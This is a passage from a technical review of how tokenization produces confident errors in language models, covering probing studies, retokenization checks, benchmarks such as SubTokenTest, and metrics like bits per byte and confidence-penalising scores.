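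The model with the original tokenizer was much more confident in its wrong predictions than the model with the extended tokenizer when the missing piece was a character that only the original tokenizer split. This was also true for words that both tokenizers split. For pieces that were single tokens in both vocabularies, the model with the extended tokenizer was more confident when wrong, and it was also less accurate overall.

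Seo and colleagues conclude that the extended tokenizer makes a model more cautious, but part of the difference may come from how they measured confidence. They divided the probability of the most likely token at each step by the average for the earlier steps. Splitting a character into three bytes adds steps with few possible continuations, where the top probability can be high even if the model has chosen the wrong character. This is the same distortion as in the three-token name.

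### An experiment that would fill the gap

No study appears to have measured calibration specifically on errors caused by tokenization. The simplest study would test Llama-3.1-8B on sums of ten-digit numbers, because Zheng and colleagues have already used a retokenization test to link many of its errors on these sums to the default digit grouping.

1. Generate 1,000 new sums and give each to the model twice, once with the digits grouped from the left, as the tokenizer does by default, and once from the right.
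2. Sample 20 answers to each version and take the most common total as the model's answer. Use the share of samples that agree with it as the confidence. This measure doesn't depend on how many tokens the total has.
3. In a separate turn, ask for a stated confidence, with the same wording for both versions.
4. Compute accuracy, average confidence and ECE for each grouping.

Suppose accuracy rises from 36.5% with the default grouping to about 70% with the other, as it did for Zheng and colleagues, but average confidence is 70% with both. The model would be overconfident by about 34 points with the default grouping and hardly at all with the other, so the errors caused by the default grouping would be confident ones. If confidence instead rose from about 37% to 70% along with accuracy, the model's uncertainty would already reflect the difficulty caused by the default grouping. With 1,000 sums,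 each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is small enough to tell these outcomes apart.

The evaluator should not select only the sums that the model got wrong, because accuracy on those is zero and any confidence would look like overconfidence. Choosing questions that the model gets wrong in nearly every sample would be even worse, since a model that repeats the same wrong total has high confidence by this measure.

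To test whether a model is more confident in tokenization errors than in other errors, an evaluator can first use one set of sums to find which kinds the model solves more accurately when the digits are regrouped and which stay equally hard. The evaluator can then compare the model's confidence in its errors on new sums of both kinds, matched for length and for accuracy with the default grouping. The same design would work for letter counts and for names that contain a glitch token, although single letters are much less familiar to a model than regrouped digits, which could itself lower confidence.

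## Catching the error: what the model can notice and what outside checks can

Readers can't tell from a model's confident tone that an answer is wrong, so the error has to be detected another way. An evaluator may find the right answer in the model's internal state, the model may be able to report that it is unsure, or a program that doesn't rely on the model may flag the answer. One of these methods can work when another fails. For example, a model can encode the right letter count but write the wrong one and report that it is certain.

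### Reading a letter count from inside the model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from a model's internal state, such as how many p's a word contains. If the probe works on words that weren't in its training data, that state must contain information about the count.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues used probes in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the study in which small Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to most letter-counting questions. For each letter, they collected about 1,000 words per possible count and probed the model's internal state at each word's last token. The probes were right more than 80% of the time at most layers of every model. The models' answers were little better than guesses, but the probes could recover the count even when the model answered incorrectly.

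In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens exceeded 90% accuracy in the early layers, and probes at the end of the word stayed above 80%. Accuracy was always below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. The model therefore recovers most letters and combines them across tokens, but some of that information doesn't reach the end of the prompt. This is evidence against hidden letters as the main cause of these errors, although they could still cause some, since the probes also made mistakes.

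### Where the count disappears

To see when the wrong answer takes over, the researchers used the logit lens, which treats the state at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and calculates which answer the model would give. For about 100 questions that each model got wrong, they tracked the gap between the probabilities of the model's eventual answer and the correct one. The gap widened in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answers "1", and by about 7% in Llama-3.2-3B, whose answers are close to random.

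Datta and colleagues conclude that late layers suppress a correct answer, but the Qwen result also has a simpler explanation. The model's last layers may favor "1" whatever the question, which would lower the correct answer's score when that answer is two or three and raise it when it is one. An analysis of only wrong answers would pick out the cases where this bias does harm.

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the answer. The researchers run the model on two prompts, for example one that asks for the a's in "apple" (one) and one that asks for the a's in "ada" (two). They save the internal states from the "apple" run, paste one of them into the "ada" run and measure how far the model moves back towards the answer for "apple":

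restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

"Clean" is the model's preference for the "apple" answer in the "apple" run, "corrupted" is that preference in the "ada" run, and "patched" is that preference in the "ada" run with the pasted state. If the three values are 2, −1 and 0.5, the pasted state restores half of the lost preference.

No attention layer restored much, and the effects of less than 5% were scattered over many layers, so these models don't seem to have a dedicated route for letter counts. One component of Qwen2.5-3B's final layer had a negative effect of 10% to 15%, which is some support for late interference.

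All the models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, the correct counts were only one, two or three, and each model had to answer in a single pass without reasoning. The larger and instruction-tuned versions behaved much like the smaller ones, but we can't infer from this how a frontier model behaves when it spells the word out before counting.

### Whether the model uses the count that a probe finds

A probe can pick up information that plays no part in the answer. Dai and Fan found this in six open models that counted identical items. Their probes could read the count at every depth they examined, but changing the last token's state along the direction the probe read almost never changed the answer. Copying the whole final-layer state from another prompt did change it, so the answer depended on parts of the state that the probe wasn't reading.

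In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) offers a geometric explanation. Qwen3-8B read short passages and had to say how many of something, such as cats, they mentioned. When its answers were restricted to single digits, it was right 13.7% of the time, compared with 98.7% for a probe. The direction that encoded the count was almost at right angles to the directions the output layer uses for digits. Retraining only the nine digit rows of the output layer raised accuracy to 60.7% in the restricted test but left it at 0% in ordinary generation. Retraining parts of the attention layers raised accuracy in ordinary generation from 7.2% to at least 94.5%.

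The near-right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The experimenter had also already located the items for the main probe, which read an average of the model's states at each mention of the animal. The untrained model's score in ordinary generation ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on the prompt and the length allowed for the answer, which suggests that some failures were due to format.

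The same gap between internal count and answer appears when tokenization hides no letters. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters to count the words in lists of 3 to 15. With common English words, Qwen2.5-32B was right on every ten-item list but on only 5% of eleven-item lists. After writing the first digit of its answer to an eleven-item list, it gave "2" a probability of 0.885 as the second digit and the correct "1" only 0.111, which is a confident error by token probability. Across the seven models, probes still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of wrong answers, compared with about 7% for a control with shuffled labels.

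Fragmentation didn't explain the errors. All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the lists of random strings had up to about four times as many tokens per item. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. But if models fail in this way on whole words, a readable letter count beside a wrong answer doesn't show that the tokenizer caused the error.

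### A probe as an alarm

An evaluator could flag an answer whenever the probe's count differs from the model's. Ait Hou and colleagues didn't test this method, but their results for Qwen2.5-32B on 520 lists show roughly how it would perform.

| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 349 | 17 | 366 |
| Model wrong | 131 | 23 | 154 |

The alarm would catch at least 131 of the 154 errors (85%) and go off falsely on 17 of the 366 correct answers (5%). It would also catch any of the other 23 errors where the probe and the model gave different wrong counts.

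These figures are good, but the probe has little practical use for counting. It requires access to the model's internal state and training examples with known counts, and it didn't work on lists longer than those in its training data. Anyone who can produce such examples can count the items with a line of code. A probe is more useful if it predicts when the model needs help. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) trains one to judge whether a model can answer a question itself or should use a tool such as a calculator.

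### When a model returns the same word in new tokens

To notice tokenization errors, a model must at least recognise a word when its tokens change. The closest test of this is a set of word-replacement trials by Ayoobi and colleagues, in which models sometimes returned the original word in different tokens. The researchers call these cases phantom edits and sort them into eight types.

| Type | Example |
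|---|---|
| Leading space added or dropped | "February" with a space in its token → "February" without one |
| Space split off or joined on | "Guy" with a space in its token → space + Guy |
| Newline in place of a space | "However" with a space in its token → newline + However |
| Whole word split up | unbelievable → un + bel + ievable |
| Name split in a new place | Jub + ilee → J + ub + ilee |
| Word split at a prefix | repaid → re + paid |
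| Acronym split | HIV → H + IV |
| Plural or possessive "s" split off | rights → right + s |

Phantom edits occurred in every model family, in both large and small models. After the researchers blocked the tokens involved, the rate fell to roughly 0% to 5% of trials. It did not always reach zero because models sometimes found another segmentation. In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced one token with another. Overall, about 78% kept the same number of tokens, 19.7% used more and 2.3% used fewer.

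Ayoobi and colleagues classified only the outputs and didn't ask the models what they had changed, so it's unclear whether the models mistook the new tokens for a new word. The brackets around each target word could explain many of the single-token cases. The opening bracket separates the word from the space that precedes it in running text, so a model that copies the word and drops the brackets will write a different token without attempting an edit.

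Whatever the cause, the models failed to replace the word and didn't correct the mistake. A program that compares the old and new words, ignoring spaces, would catch every case where the word stayed the same.

### A wrong count followed by correct code

A model may also have a reliable method available and not use it. In December 2024, the linguist Mark Liberman asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how many times the letter e occurs in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. According to Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*, ChatGPT listed counts word by word and gave a total of 56, although its counts added up to 55 and the correct number is 50. It left out some words and miscounted others, such as "becomes", which it gave three e's, and "powers", which it gave none.

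Liberman then asked for the total again. This time ChatGPT answered 50 and supplied a short program that counted the letters correctly.

One commenter called tokenization the root cause. Tokenization hides letters from the model, which may have contributed to the miscounts within words. But this can't explain why ChatGPT added its own numbers incorrectly, and it probably doesn't explain why ChatGPT left words out. The first answer showed no sign of doubt, although the model could write code that would have exposed the error. We also can't conclude that ChatGPT noticed its mistake, because being asked the question again was a hint that something was wrong. This was a single conversation with a model that is now old.

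### Knowing when to spell a word out

No published study appears to have tested whether models can identify their own token boundaries. *Can I understand what I create?* (2024) comes closest, testing models on text they had generated. GPT-4 gave the correct total number of words only 3% of the time, and GPT-3.5 never did. But words aren't tokens, and poor counting alone could explain these scores.

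Researchers could directly test whether a model can tell which words are split into several tokens by asking it about several hundred words and comparing its answers with the tokenizer's output. The single-token and multi-token words would have to be matched in length and frequency, since a model could otherwise do well by guessing that long, rare words are split. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could identify the letters in its tokens.

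It would be more useful for a model to know when to spell a word out. Many reasoning models don't have to decide, because they work through every problem. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) used 10,000 words with at least three copies of the target letter and at least one double letter. It reports that long-reasoning models didn't skip or shorten their reasoning when instructed to answer directly. This habit can prevent errors even when the model doesn't detect a risk. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites two earlier studies which found that explicit reasoning, rather than scale or fine-tuning, reliably makes models count letters correctly.

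### Training a model to report doubt

Small models usually state high confidence whether or not they are right, but their internal state may be more informative. Cacioli cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that the signals for calibration and stated confidence lie in unrelated directions inside the model. A model could therefore contain a usable signal of doubt that never affects what it writes, much as it can contain a letter count that doesn't affect its answer.

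Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state its confidence more accurately. If it stated confidence *p*, it earned 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and lost *p*² for a wrong one. A model whose true chance of being right is *q* can then expect

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*qp* − *p*².

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence equals its chance of being right. With a 60% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.36 if it states 60% and about 0.24 if it states 95%. After training, the expected calibration error fell from 38.3 to 4.9 points, while accuracy hardly changed (34.5% to 35.8%). The share of wrong answers that the researchers classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

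In a second version, the model learned to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned 0 points with the marker and lost 2 without it. Combined with a small probe that selected which markers to act on, this training raised the share of wrong answers flagged from 15.1% to 88.2%. On a broader set of six question collections, without the probe, the marker appeared in 58.7% of wrong answers, up from 38.0%.

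The questions were factual, and the researchers didn't vary the tokens or test spelling. This kind of training might work for letter counts, where a model could learn that it often gets such questions wrong. It seems less likely to work for a misread drug name, because the model may have no uncertainty to report.

### Asking again in different tokens

An outside evaluator could use retokenization to detect possible errors without knowing the correct answer. The evaluator chooses several ways to split the important word or number into tokens in advance, asks the same question with each, and flags the answer if the responses disagree. For example, if an open model counted two r's in "strawberry" when the word was split as straw + berry or st + raw + berry, but three when every letter had its own token, the evaluator would flag the answer.

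No study appears to have measured how many errors this check catches, but the retokenization results of Zheng and colleagues imply a minimum for Llama-3.1-8B. Grouping digits from the right cut the model's errors on ten-digit sums by more than half, so comparing answers from the two groupings would flag at least that share of the errors made with the default grouping. For letter counting, the minimum is only about a fifth. The true rates could be higher, because two wrong answers can also differ.

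Sathe, Aggarwal and Sitaram (2024), in *Improving Self Consistency in LLMs through Probabilistic Tokenization*, used several segmentations to improve answers rather than flag them. They gave seven models 64 segmentations of each question and took the most common answer. On three maths benchmarks and one of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy rose by an average of 17.11% relative to a direct answer in default tokens. Taking the most common of 64 ordinary samples gave a rise of 16.39%. Both methods also had the models reason step by step, unlike the direct answers, so much of the improvement may come from the reasoning.

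The small advantage for segmentation depends on one model, Mamba-2.8B, which did badly with ordinary sampling. Averaged over the other six models, ordinary sampling does better, at about 20% versus 18%. An error detector based on segmentations would therefore have to outperform one based on repeated samples, which is simpler and works with hosted models that accept only text.

Unfamiliar tokens also cause false alarms. Jain and colleagues found that retokenized prompts produced more varied programs than repeated sampling did on most programming tasks. Correct programs were about equally varied under both methods, so much of the extra disagreement probably came from new mistakes. Retokenization also used more prompt tokens than repeated sampling.

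### Errors that every segmentation shares

If the model counts badly, doesn't know a fact or defaults to "1", it will usually make the same mistake however the text is segmented. The robustness that Zheng and colleagues found makes this more likely, since a model that recognises the same word in different tokens will tend to give the same wrong answer about it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing sampled answers, which gives little evidence when the same wrong meaning repeats. Adding token probabilities helps, but consistently confident errors remain hard to identify.

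Extra segmentations can't solve this. Suppose half of a model's errors occur under every segmentation, each other error has a 50% chance of recurring under any given alternative, and a right answer has a 90% chance of staying right. The evaluator flags any disagreement with the default answer. If the alternatives are independent, the results are as follows.

| Alternative segmentations | Errors caught | False alarms on right answers |
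|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 38% | 19% |
| 4 | 47% | 34% |
| 8 | 50% | 57% |

The share of errors caught can't exceed 50%, while false alarms keep rising. Requiring several alternatives to disagree would reduce false alarms, but more errors would go undetected. An evaluator should choose the rule on one set of questions and test it on another.

For the same reason, agreement among segmentations doesn't confirm an answer. It suggests only that the particular choice of tokens didn't matter.

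### Checking the input instead of the answer

Some checks flag risky text before the model answers. One compares the input with a list of known glitch tokens. Another flags words that split into unusually many tokens. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this second check as a way to find typos. Used alone, it achieved an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of typos found with the share of flags that were right, and its maximum is 1. Adding word rarity and how unlikely the word was according to a small language model raised the score to between 0.77 and 0.81.

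Finding the typos didn't help the models much. The study tested repairs on four open models and two benchmarks, with 100 questions for each combination. None of the eight combinations showed a significant recovery of the lost accuracy, and one got significantly worse. The study left two other repairs out of the main test because they would have rewritten every flagged word in new tokens, and the detector wrongly flagged words 22% to 25% of the time.

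A detector of this kind flags unusual words, but most answers about them may be right. It would also miss "strawberry" when the tokenizer makes it a single token. For letter counts and sums, a program that recomputes the answer is far more reliable than any such detector. Claims about people, drugs or companies can't be checked this way, so the detector's quality matters most for them.

### How many flags are right

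Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a check flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Right answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags are right, or 27%. A reviewer would examine almost three correct answers for every error found, and 15 errors would still get through. In general, if a share *e* of the answers is wrong, and the check catches a share *c* of those and falsely flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

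*ce* / (*ce* + *f*(1 − *e*)).

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common errors are. If 400 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same check would raise 280 correct flags and 60 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be right. A check can therefore do well on a test full of difficult questions but overwhelm its users with false alarms in ordinary use. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 83.2% of flags were right, but the model trained to use the marker answered only 28.5% of questions correctly across the six collections.

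If 50 of 1,000 answers contain errors and 70% of those errors are caught, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 3.7% for half of the flags to be correct.

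## Building an evaluation that shows these errors

How useful a check is depends on how common the errors are. To measure that, an evaluator needs questions that resemble the text people send to the model. The questions should also let the evaluator separate the effects of tokenization from those of long words, rare words and poor counting, which often occur together with the splitting of words into many tokens.

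### Choosing the strings

The evaluator should begin with a list of the strings that matter to users, such as the drug names in a pharmacy's catalogue or the account numbers and payment amounts a bank handles. Testing a random sample from the list gives an estimate of how often errors occur. Keeping only the questions that some model has failed makes the test harder, but its error rate is then a poor guide to ordinary use.

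The correct answers need balancing too, because a model that answers "1" to every letter-counting question would score 50% if half the words contained the letter exactly once.

An accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 strings and about 5 points with 400. The margin for each group depends on the number of strings in that group, so a test that compares several groups needs thousands of strings.

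### Avoiding famous examples

Once a question such as how many r's are in "strawberry" spreads online, the question and its answer end up in later models' training data, so a correct answer may be memorized.

Google researchers avoided this problem in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of simple questions. They used widely shared posts about model failures to decide which abilities to test, then wrote new questions for each ability. They also keep 432 of the 544 questions private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

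It is easier to generate new questions about characters with a program, which can also compute the answers. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) builds its benchmark this way, with settings that control the difficulty. An evaluator can generate a new set for every round of testing, which is safer than reusing private questions because running a question on a hosted model sends it to the developer.

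A famous item can still serve as a test for memorised answers. Suppose a model counts the r's in "strawberry" correctly 20 times out of 20, but is right only 65% of the time on 100 other common ten-letter words that contain some letter three times and have the same number of tokens. The model has probably memorised the answer for "strawberry".

### Balancing length, rarity and fragmentation

Rarity can easily look like a tokenization effect, as in a study by Roberts and colleagues. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the coordinates of about 48,000 towns and cities, and its errors were larger for places whose names had fewer characters per token. The researchers suggest that well-known places appear more often in training text, which gives their names longer tokens and also teaches the model where they are. They apparently measured the names with GPT's tokenizer. If so, the splits they counted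 can't have caused Gemini's errors, because Gemini never received them.

To separate these causes, the evaluator can sort candidate words into three levels each of length, frequency and number of tokens, which makes 27 groups, or 2,700 words at 100 per group. Some groups will be nearly empty, since few short, common words split into three tokens. The evaluator should therefore compare one-token and three-token words only at the lengths and frequencies where both exist. CharBench balanced its words by length alone, so rarity could also explain differences between tokens.

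A test set balanced for one tokenizer won't be balanced for another. The evaluator should therefore give all models the same words from a large pool, then sort the results by how each model's tokenizer splits those words. Even a well-balanced set shows only a correlation between segmentation and errors, so testing whether tokenization causes the errors still requires retokenizing the words or comparing models trained with different tokenizers.

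### Reasoning and tools

Whether to allow reasoning depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A direct answer shows what the model can recover from its tokens in one pass, while reasoning lets it spell the word out first. If the model can run code, the score mostly measures whether it recognises that it needs a program and copies the result correctly.

If possible, the evaluator should run all three versions on the same items and report the scores separately, along with the number of tokens the model used. Some reasoning models can't answer directly, so their results should go in a separate column from those of models that answered directly.

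### Recording the segmentation of a closed model

OpenAI publishes a tokenizer library for its closed models, but Anthropic's tokenizer is harder to study. Roberts and colleagues could only estimate how Claude 4.5 splits words. They give eight tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" in one place and nine in another.

If a service reports only the number of tokens, the evaluator can estimate where the tokenizer splits a word by adding one letter at a time and checking the count. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, the counts for "lowest" would be as follows.

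| Text | l | lo | low | lowe | lowes | lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The count rises after "low", which correctly suggests the segmentation low + est. But a tokenizer can join earlier pieces when more letters follow. If the toy vocabulary also contained "new" and "newest", the count would rise to two at "newe" and fall back to one at "newest". So the evaluator should treat these cuts as estimates and record the count for the complete word separately.

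This test should use the word in its real prompt, because a space or quotation mark before the word can change its tokens. Subtracting the count for the same prompt without the word removes any tokens the service adds to every message. The evaluator should also record the date of the test, since a developer can change the tokenizer with a new model.

### SubTokenTest: from puzzles to practical tasks

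Few people need a chatbot to count letters. Hou and colleagues therefore tested nine models on ten tasks that are more practical but still depend on individual characters, with 1,700 items in total. The table gives results for five of the models, two of which (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5) are reasoning models.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
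| Work out the final text from a typing log with backspaces | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Encode or decode Morse code and Caesar ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% | 0% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77% | 85% | 32% | 97% | 0% |
| Restore text with altered characters | 70% | 77% | 79% | 91% | 0% |
| Mask phone, card and ID numbers | 54% | 96% | 59% | 98% | 0% |
| Draw a table with aligned columns | 41% | 24% | 21% | 36% | 0% |
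| Answer questions about a tree diagram's structure | 78% | 95% | 43% | 96% | 14% |
| Read a map from the game Sokoban | 79% | 99% | 48% | 98% | 29% |
| Find diagonal wins in the board game Gomoku | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% | 30% |
| Find differences between two pictures made of characters (F1) | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The cipher scores understate how close the answers were, because one wrong character in a long passage makes the whole answer count as wrong. GPT-5 reproduced the whole text exactly only 40% of the time, but its answers averaged 0.96 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. In Gomoku, however, a score near a third is probably no better than guessing between a win for black, a win for white and no winner.

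The reasoning models did better on every task except drawing tables, where DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3. They also used far more tokens. On the pictures, GPT-4 averaged 79 tokens per answer and GPT-5 averaged 6,624. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in much besides reasoning, so a better comparison is between o4-mini's results with low and high reasoning budgets. The higher budget raised its score from 42% to 97% on diagonal Gomoku wins and from 20% to 47% on altered text, but only from 86% to 88% on masking.

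Hou and colleagues sort the errors into two main types and attribute the first to tokenization. In Gomoku, for example, several neighbouring stones can share a token, and DeepSeek-V3 misread the board. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test the same boards with different tokenizations. In one of their masking examples, GPT-4 may instead have applied the wrong rule, which fits the output better than tokenization does. It had to hide all but the first six and last two digits of five ID numbers, but in most of them it left the last four digits visible, as the prompt required for credit cards.

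The other type is overthinking, in which a model keeps reasoning without getting closer to the answer. DeepSeek-R1 spent more than 12,000 tokens on splitting one simple row of a Gomoku board into its squares. To measure the effect of reasoning length, the researchers set token limits for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as it worked on biological sequences. They added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop early and cut it off when it reached the limit. Its answers improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then got considerably worse.

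That result comes from one weak model on one task, and forcing a model to continue may itself cause mistakes. For o4-mini, more reasoning helped on every task. An evaluator should still test at least two reasoning budgets, because testing only one could make a model look much better or worse than it is.

### What Humanity's First Exam adds

A model that is right 97% of the time may get a few questions wrong nearly every time or many questions wrong occasionally. Kelly and colleagues designed their test to measure consistency, using 136 families of four closely related questions. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

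The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average, although each solved every family at least once. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% of families, while Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families and the weakest model 18.6%.

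If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would pass only about 70% of families (0.978^16). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. This helps with diagnosis, because an error that recurs on the same kind of question is much easier to investigate than one that appears once.

However, the exam provides little evidence about tokenization. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, mostly through misjudged positions and miscounted objects. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The model has to read those letters from a picture, even though the question sounds like a spelling question.

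Rojas reports that 228 of the 544 questions contain only text. These make up 42% of the exam but can account for at most 27% of the errors, so models did better on them than on the exam as a whole. They also cover many abilities, with only 32 questions testing whether a model can manipulate symbols by rule and 12 testing basic arithmetic. None of the reported scores compare different tokens.

The error rates don't apply to ordinary use either, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the questions may also be less clear than they seem. But the design would work well for tokenization. A family could contain four words of the same length and frequency, and an evaluator could test each one several times with its default and alternative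 tokenizations.

### How the answer format changes a score

Tokenization also affects benchmarks that have nothing to do with letters. On multiple-choice tests, the placement of the space before the answer letter affects accuracy as well as calibration. *Mind the Gap* found the largest difference in accuracy, more than 11%, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Published scores can differ for this reason alone, because evaluation programs handle the space differently, and one widely used program even handles it differently from one test to another.

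Adding solved examples to the prompt didn't remove the effect. With five examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% when the space was in the prompt and 65.8% when it was in the same token as the answer letter. When the model reasoned before answering, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer significant. Numbering the options avoided the problem, because the tokenizer always separates a space from the digit after it. The study, which tested only open-weight models, recommends keeping the space with the letter.

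The program that scores the answers can distort results more than tokenization does. Karmakar and Chatterjee scored five small models on science questions by the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 79.6% when the models answered directly but 14.2% when they reasoned first, because replies then began with words such as "Let" or "First". Searching the same replies for a final answer raised the score to 75.5%, and making each model add a single letter after its reasoning raised it to 80.8%. An evaluator who tests spelling with and without reasoning could easily mistake such a scoring failure for a tokenization effect, and should save the full replies so they can be rescored.

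Number formats need the same care, since commas in long sums or slashes in dates can raise accuracy by 10 points or more. Scores on two benchmarks aren't comparable if their number formats differ. The best solution is to run each item in both formats and report the difference in accuracy. For models that group digits in threes, the test should also include numbers of every length, so that lengths divisible by three don't dominate.

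### From perplexity per token to bits per byte

Researchers often compare language models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(total negative log-likelihood / *N*),

where the negative log-likelihood of a token is −ln of the probability the model gave it. Lower is better. But averaging over tokens causes the same distortion here as in the confidence score for a split name. A model that splits words into more tokens has a lower average perplexity on the same words, as *Ask a Local* (2025) points out.

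Bits per byte divides by the length of the text instead:

bits per byte = total negative log-likelihood in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Suppose two models read the same text of 1,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 300 |
| Average loss per token | 2.8 nats | 2.0 nats |
| Perplexity per token | 16.4 | 7.4 |
| Total loss | 560 nats | 600 nats |
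| Bits per byte | 560 / 693 = 0.81 | 600 / 693 = 0.87 |

Model B looks much better by perplexity per token, but model A gives the whole text a higher probability and so has fewer bits per byte. When a paper reports only perplexity per token, readers can convert it to perplexity per byte with the formula in *zip2zip* (2025), perplexity^(1/*η*), where *η* is the average number of bytes per token. For model A, *η* is 5, so perplexity per byte is 16.4^(1/5), or 1.75. The base-2 logarithm of 1.75 is 0.81, which matches model A's bits per byte.

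*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) uses untrained models to argue that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. Suppose model A has 100,000 vocabulary entries and model B has 32,000. Before training, each gives every token the same probability, which works out to log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits per token for A and 15.0 for B. On the text above, A would score 3.3 bits per byte and B would score 4.5, although neither has learned anything. Bits per byte is still a fair measure of how well a model and its tokenizer predict text together, but a better score could come from either one.

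Bits per byte is also a poor measure of confident errors. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares two hypothetical models on "Where's my tiramisu?", which has seven tokens and 20 bytes. Both give each correct token a probability of 0.4, so both score 0.463 bits per byte. If the first model spreads the other 0.6 over many tokens, the correct token is always its top choice. If the second gives, say, 0.5 to a single wrong token each time, the correct one is never its top choice.

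### A score that penalises confident errors

Plain accuracy rewards guessing, so the evaluator also needs a score that makes a wrong answer worse than no answer. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer when the prompt states a confidence target of 75%.

| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
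| Model C | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Model D | 70 | 25 | 5 | 70% | 70 − 15 = 55 |

Model C has the higher accuracy, but model D would mislead users a quarter as often. The right target depends on the use, and 90% might be better for drug names.

This rule treats a wrong answer at 76% confidence the same as one at 99%. If the model states its confidence as a percentage, the evaluator can also compute the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.30 at 55%, so the more confident error gets three times the penalty.

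### A reporting template

A report on tokenization errors should first give the settings that can change its results:

- the model version, the test date and the tokenizer, or how the evaluator estimated the segmentation;
- the source of the strings and whether any of them were public before the test;
- the exact prompt, including the space before the answer and the format of numbers;
- the reasoning budget and any tools;
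- how the program extracts answers, and how many replies had no usable answer or confidence;
- the confidence measure and, for token probabilities, whether it counts only the valid options.

The results can then go into one table per task. The numbers here are invented and describe a letter-counting test with 600 words, matched across the three columns for length and frequency. Confidence is the share of 20 samples that agree with the model's answer. The alternative segmentation gives every letter its own token.

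| | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 150 (75%) | 140 (70%) | 136 (68%) |
| "I don't know" | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Wrong | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 88% | 84% | 85% |
| Wrong with at least 90% confidence | 18 | 20 | 25 |
| Score with −3 for a wrong answer | 60 | 32 | 4 |
| Retokenized: errors fixed / right answers broken | 15 / 3 | 11 / 7 | 6 / 8 |
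| Default tokens again: errors fixed / right answers broken | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 6 |

The drop from 75% to 68% in the first row has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it could be chance and doesn't establish that splitting words causes errors. In the retokenization row, splitting one-token words into separate letters fixed half of the errors on them and broke only three right answers, a result that would arise by chance less than once in 100 such tests. For words of three or more tokens, retokenization did no better than asking again in the default tokens. In this example, the tokenizer probably caused many of the errors on words it left whole, while the errors on heavily split words more likely came from poor counting.

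## Choosing a remedy

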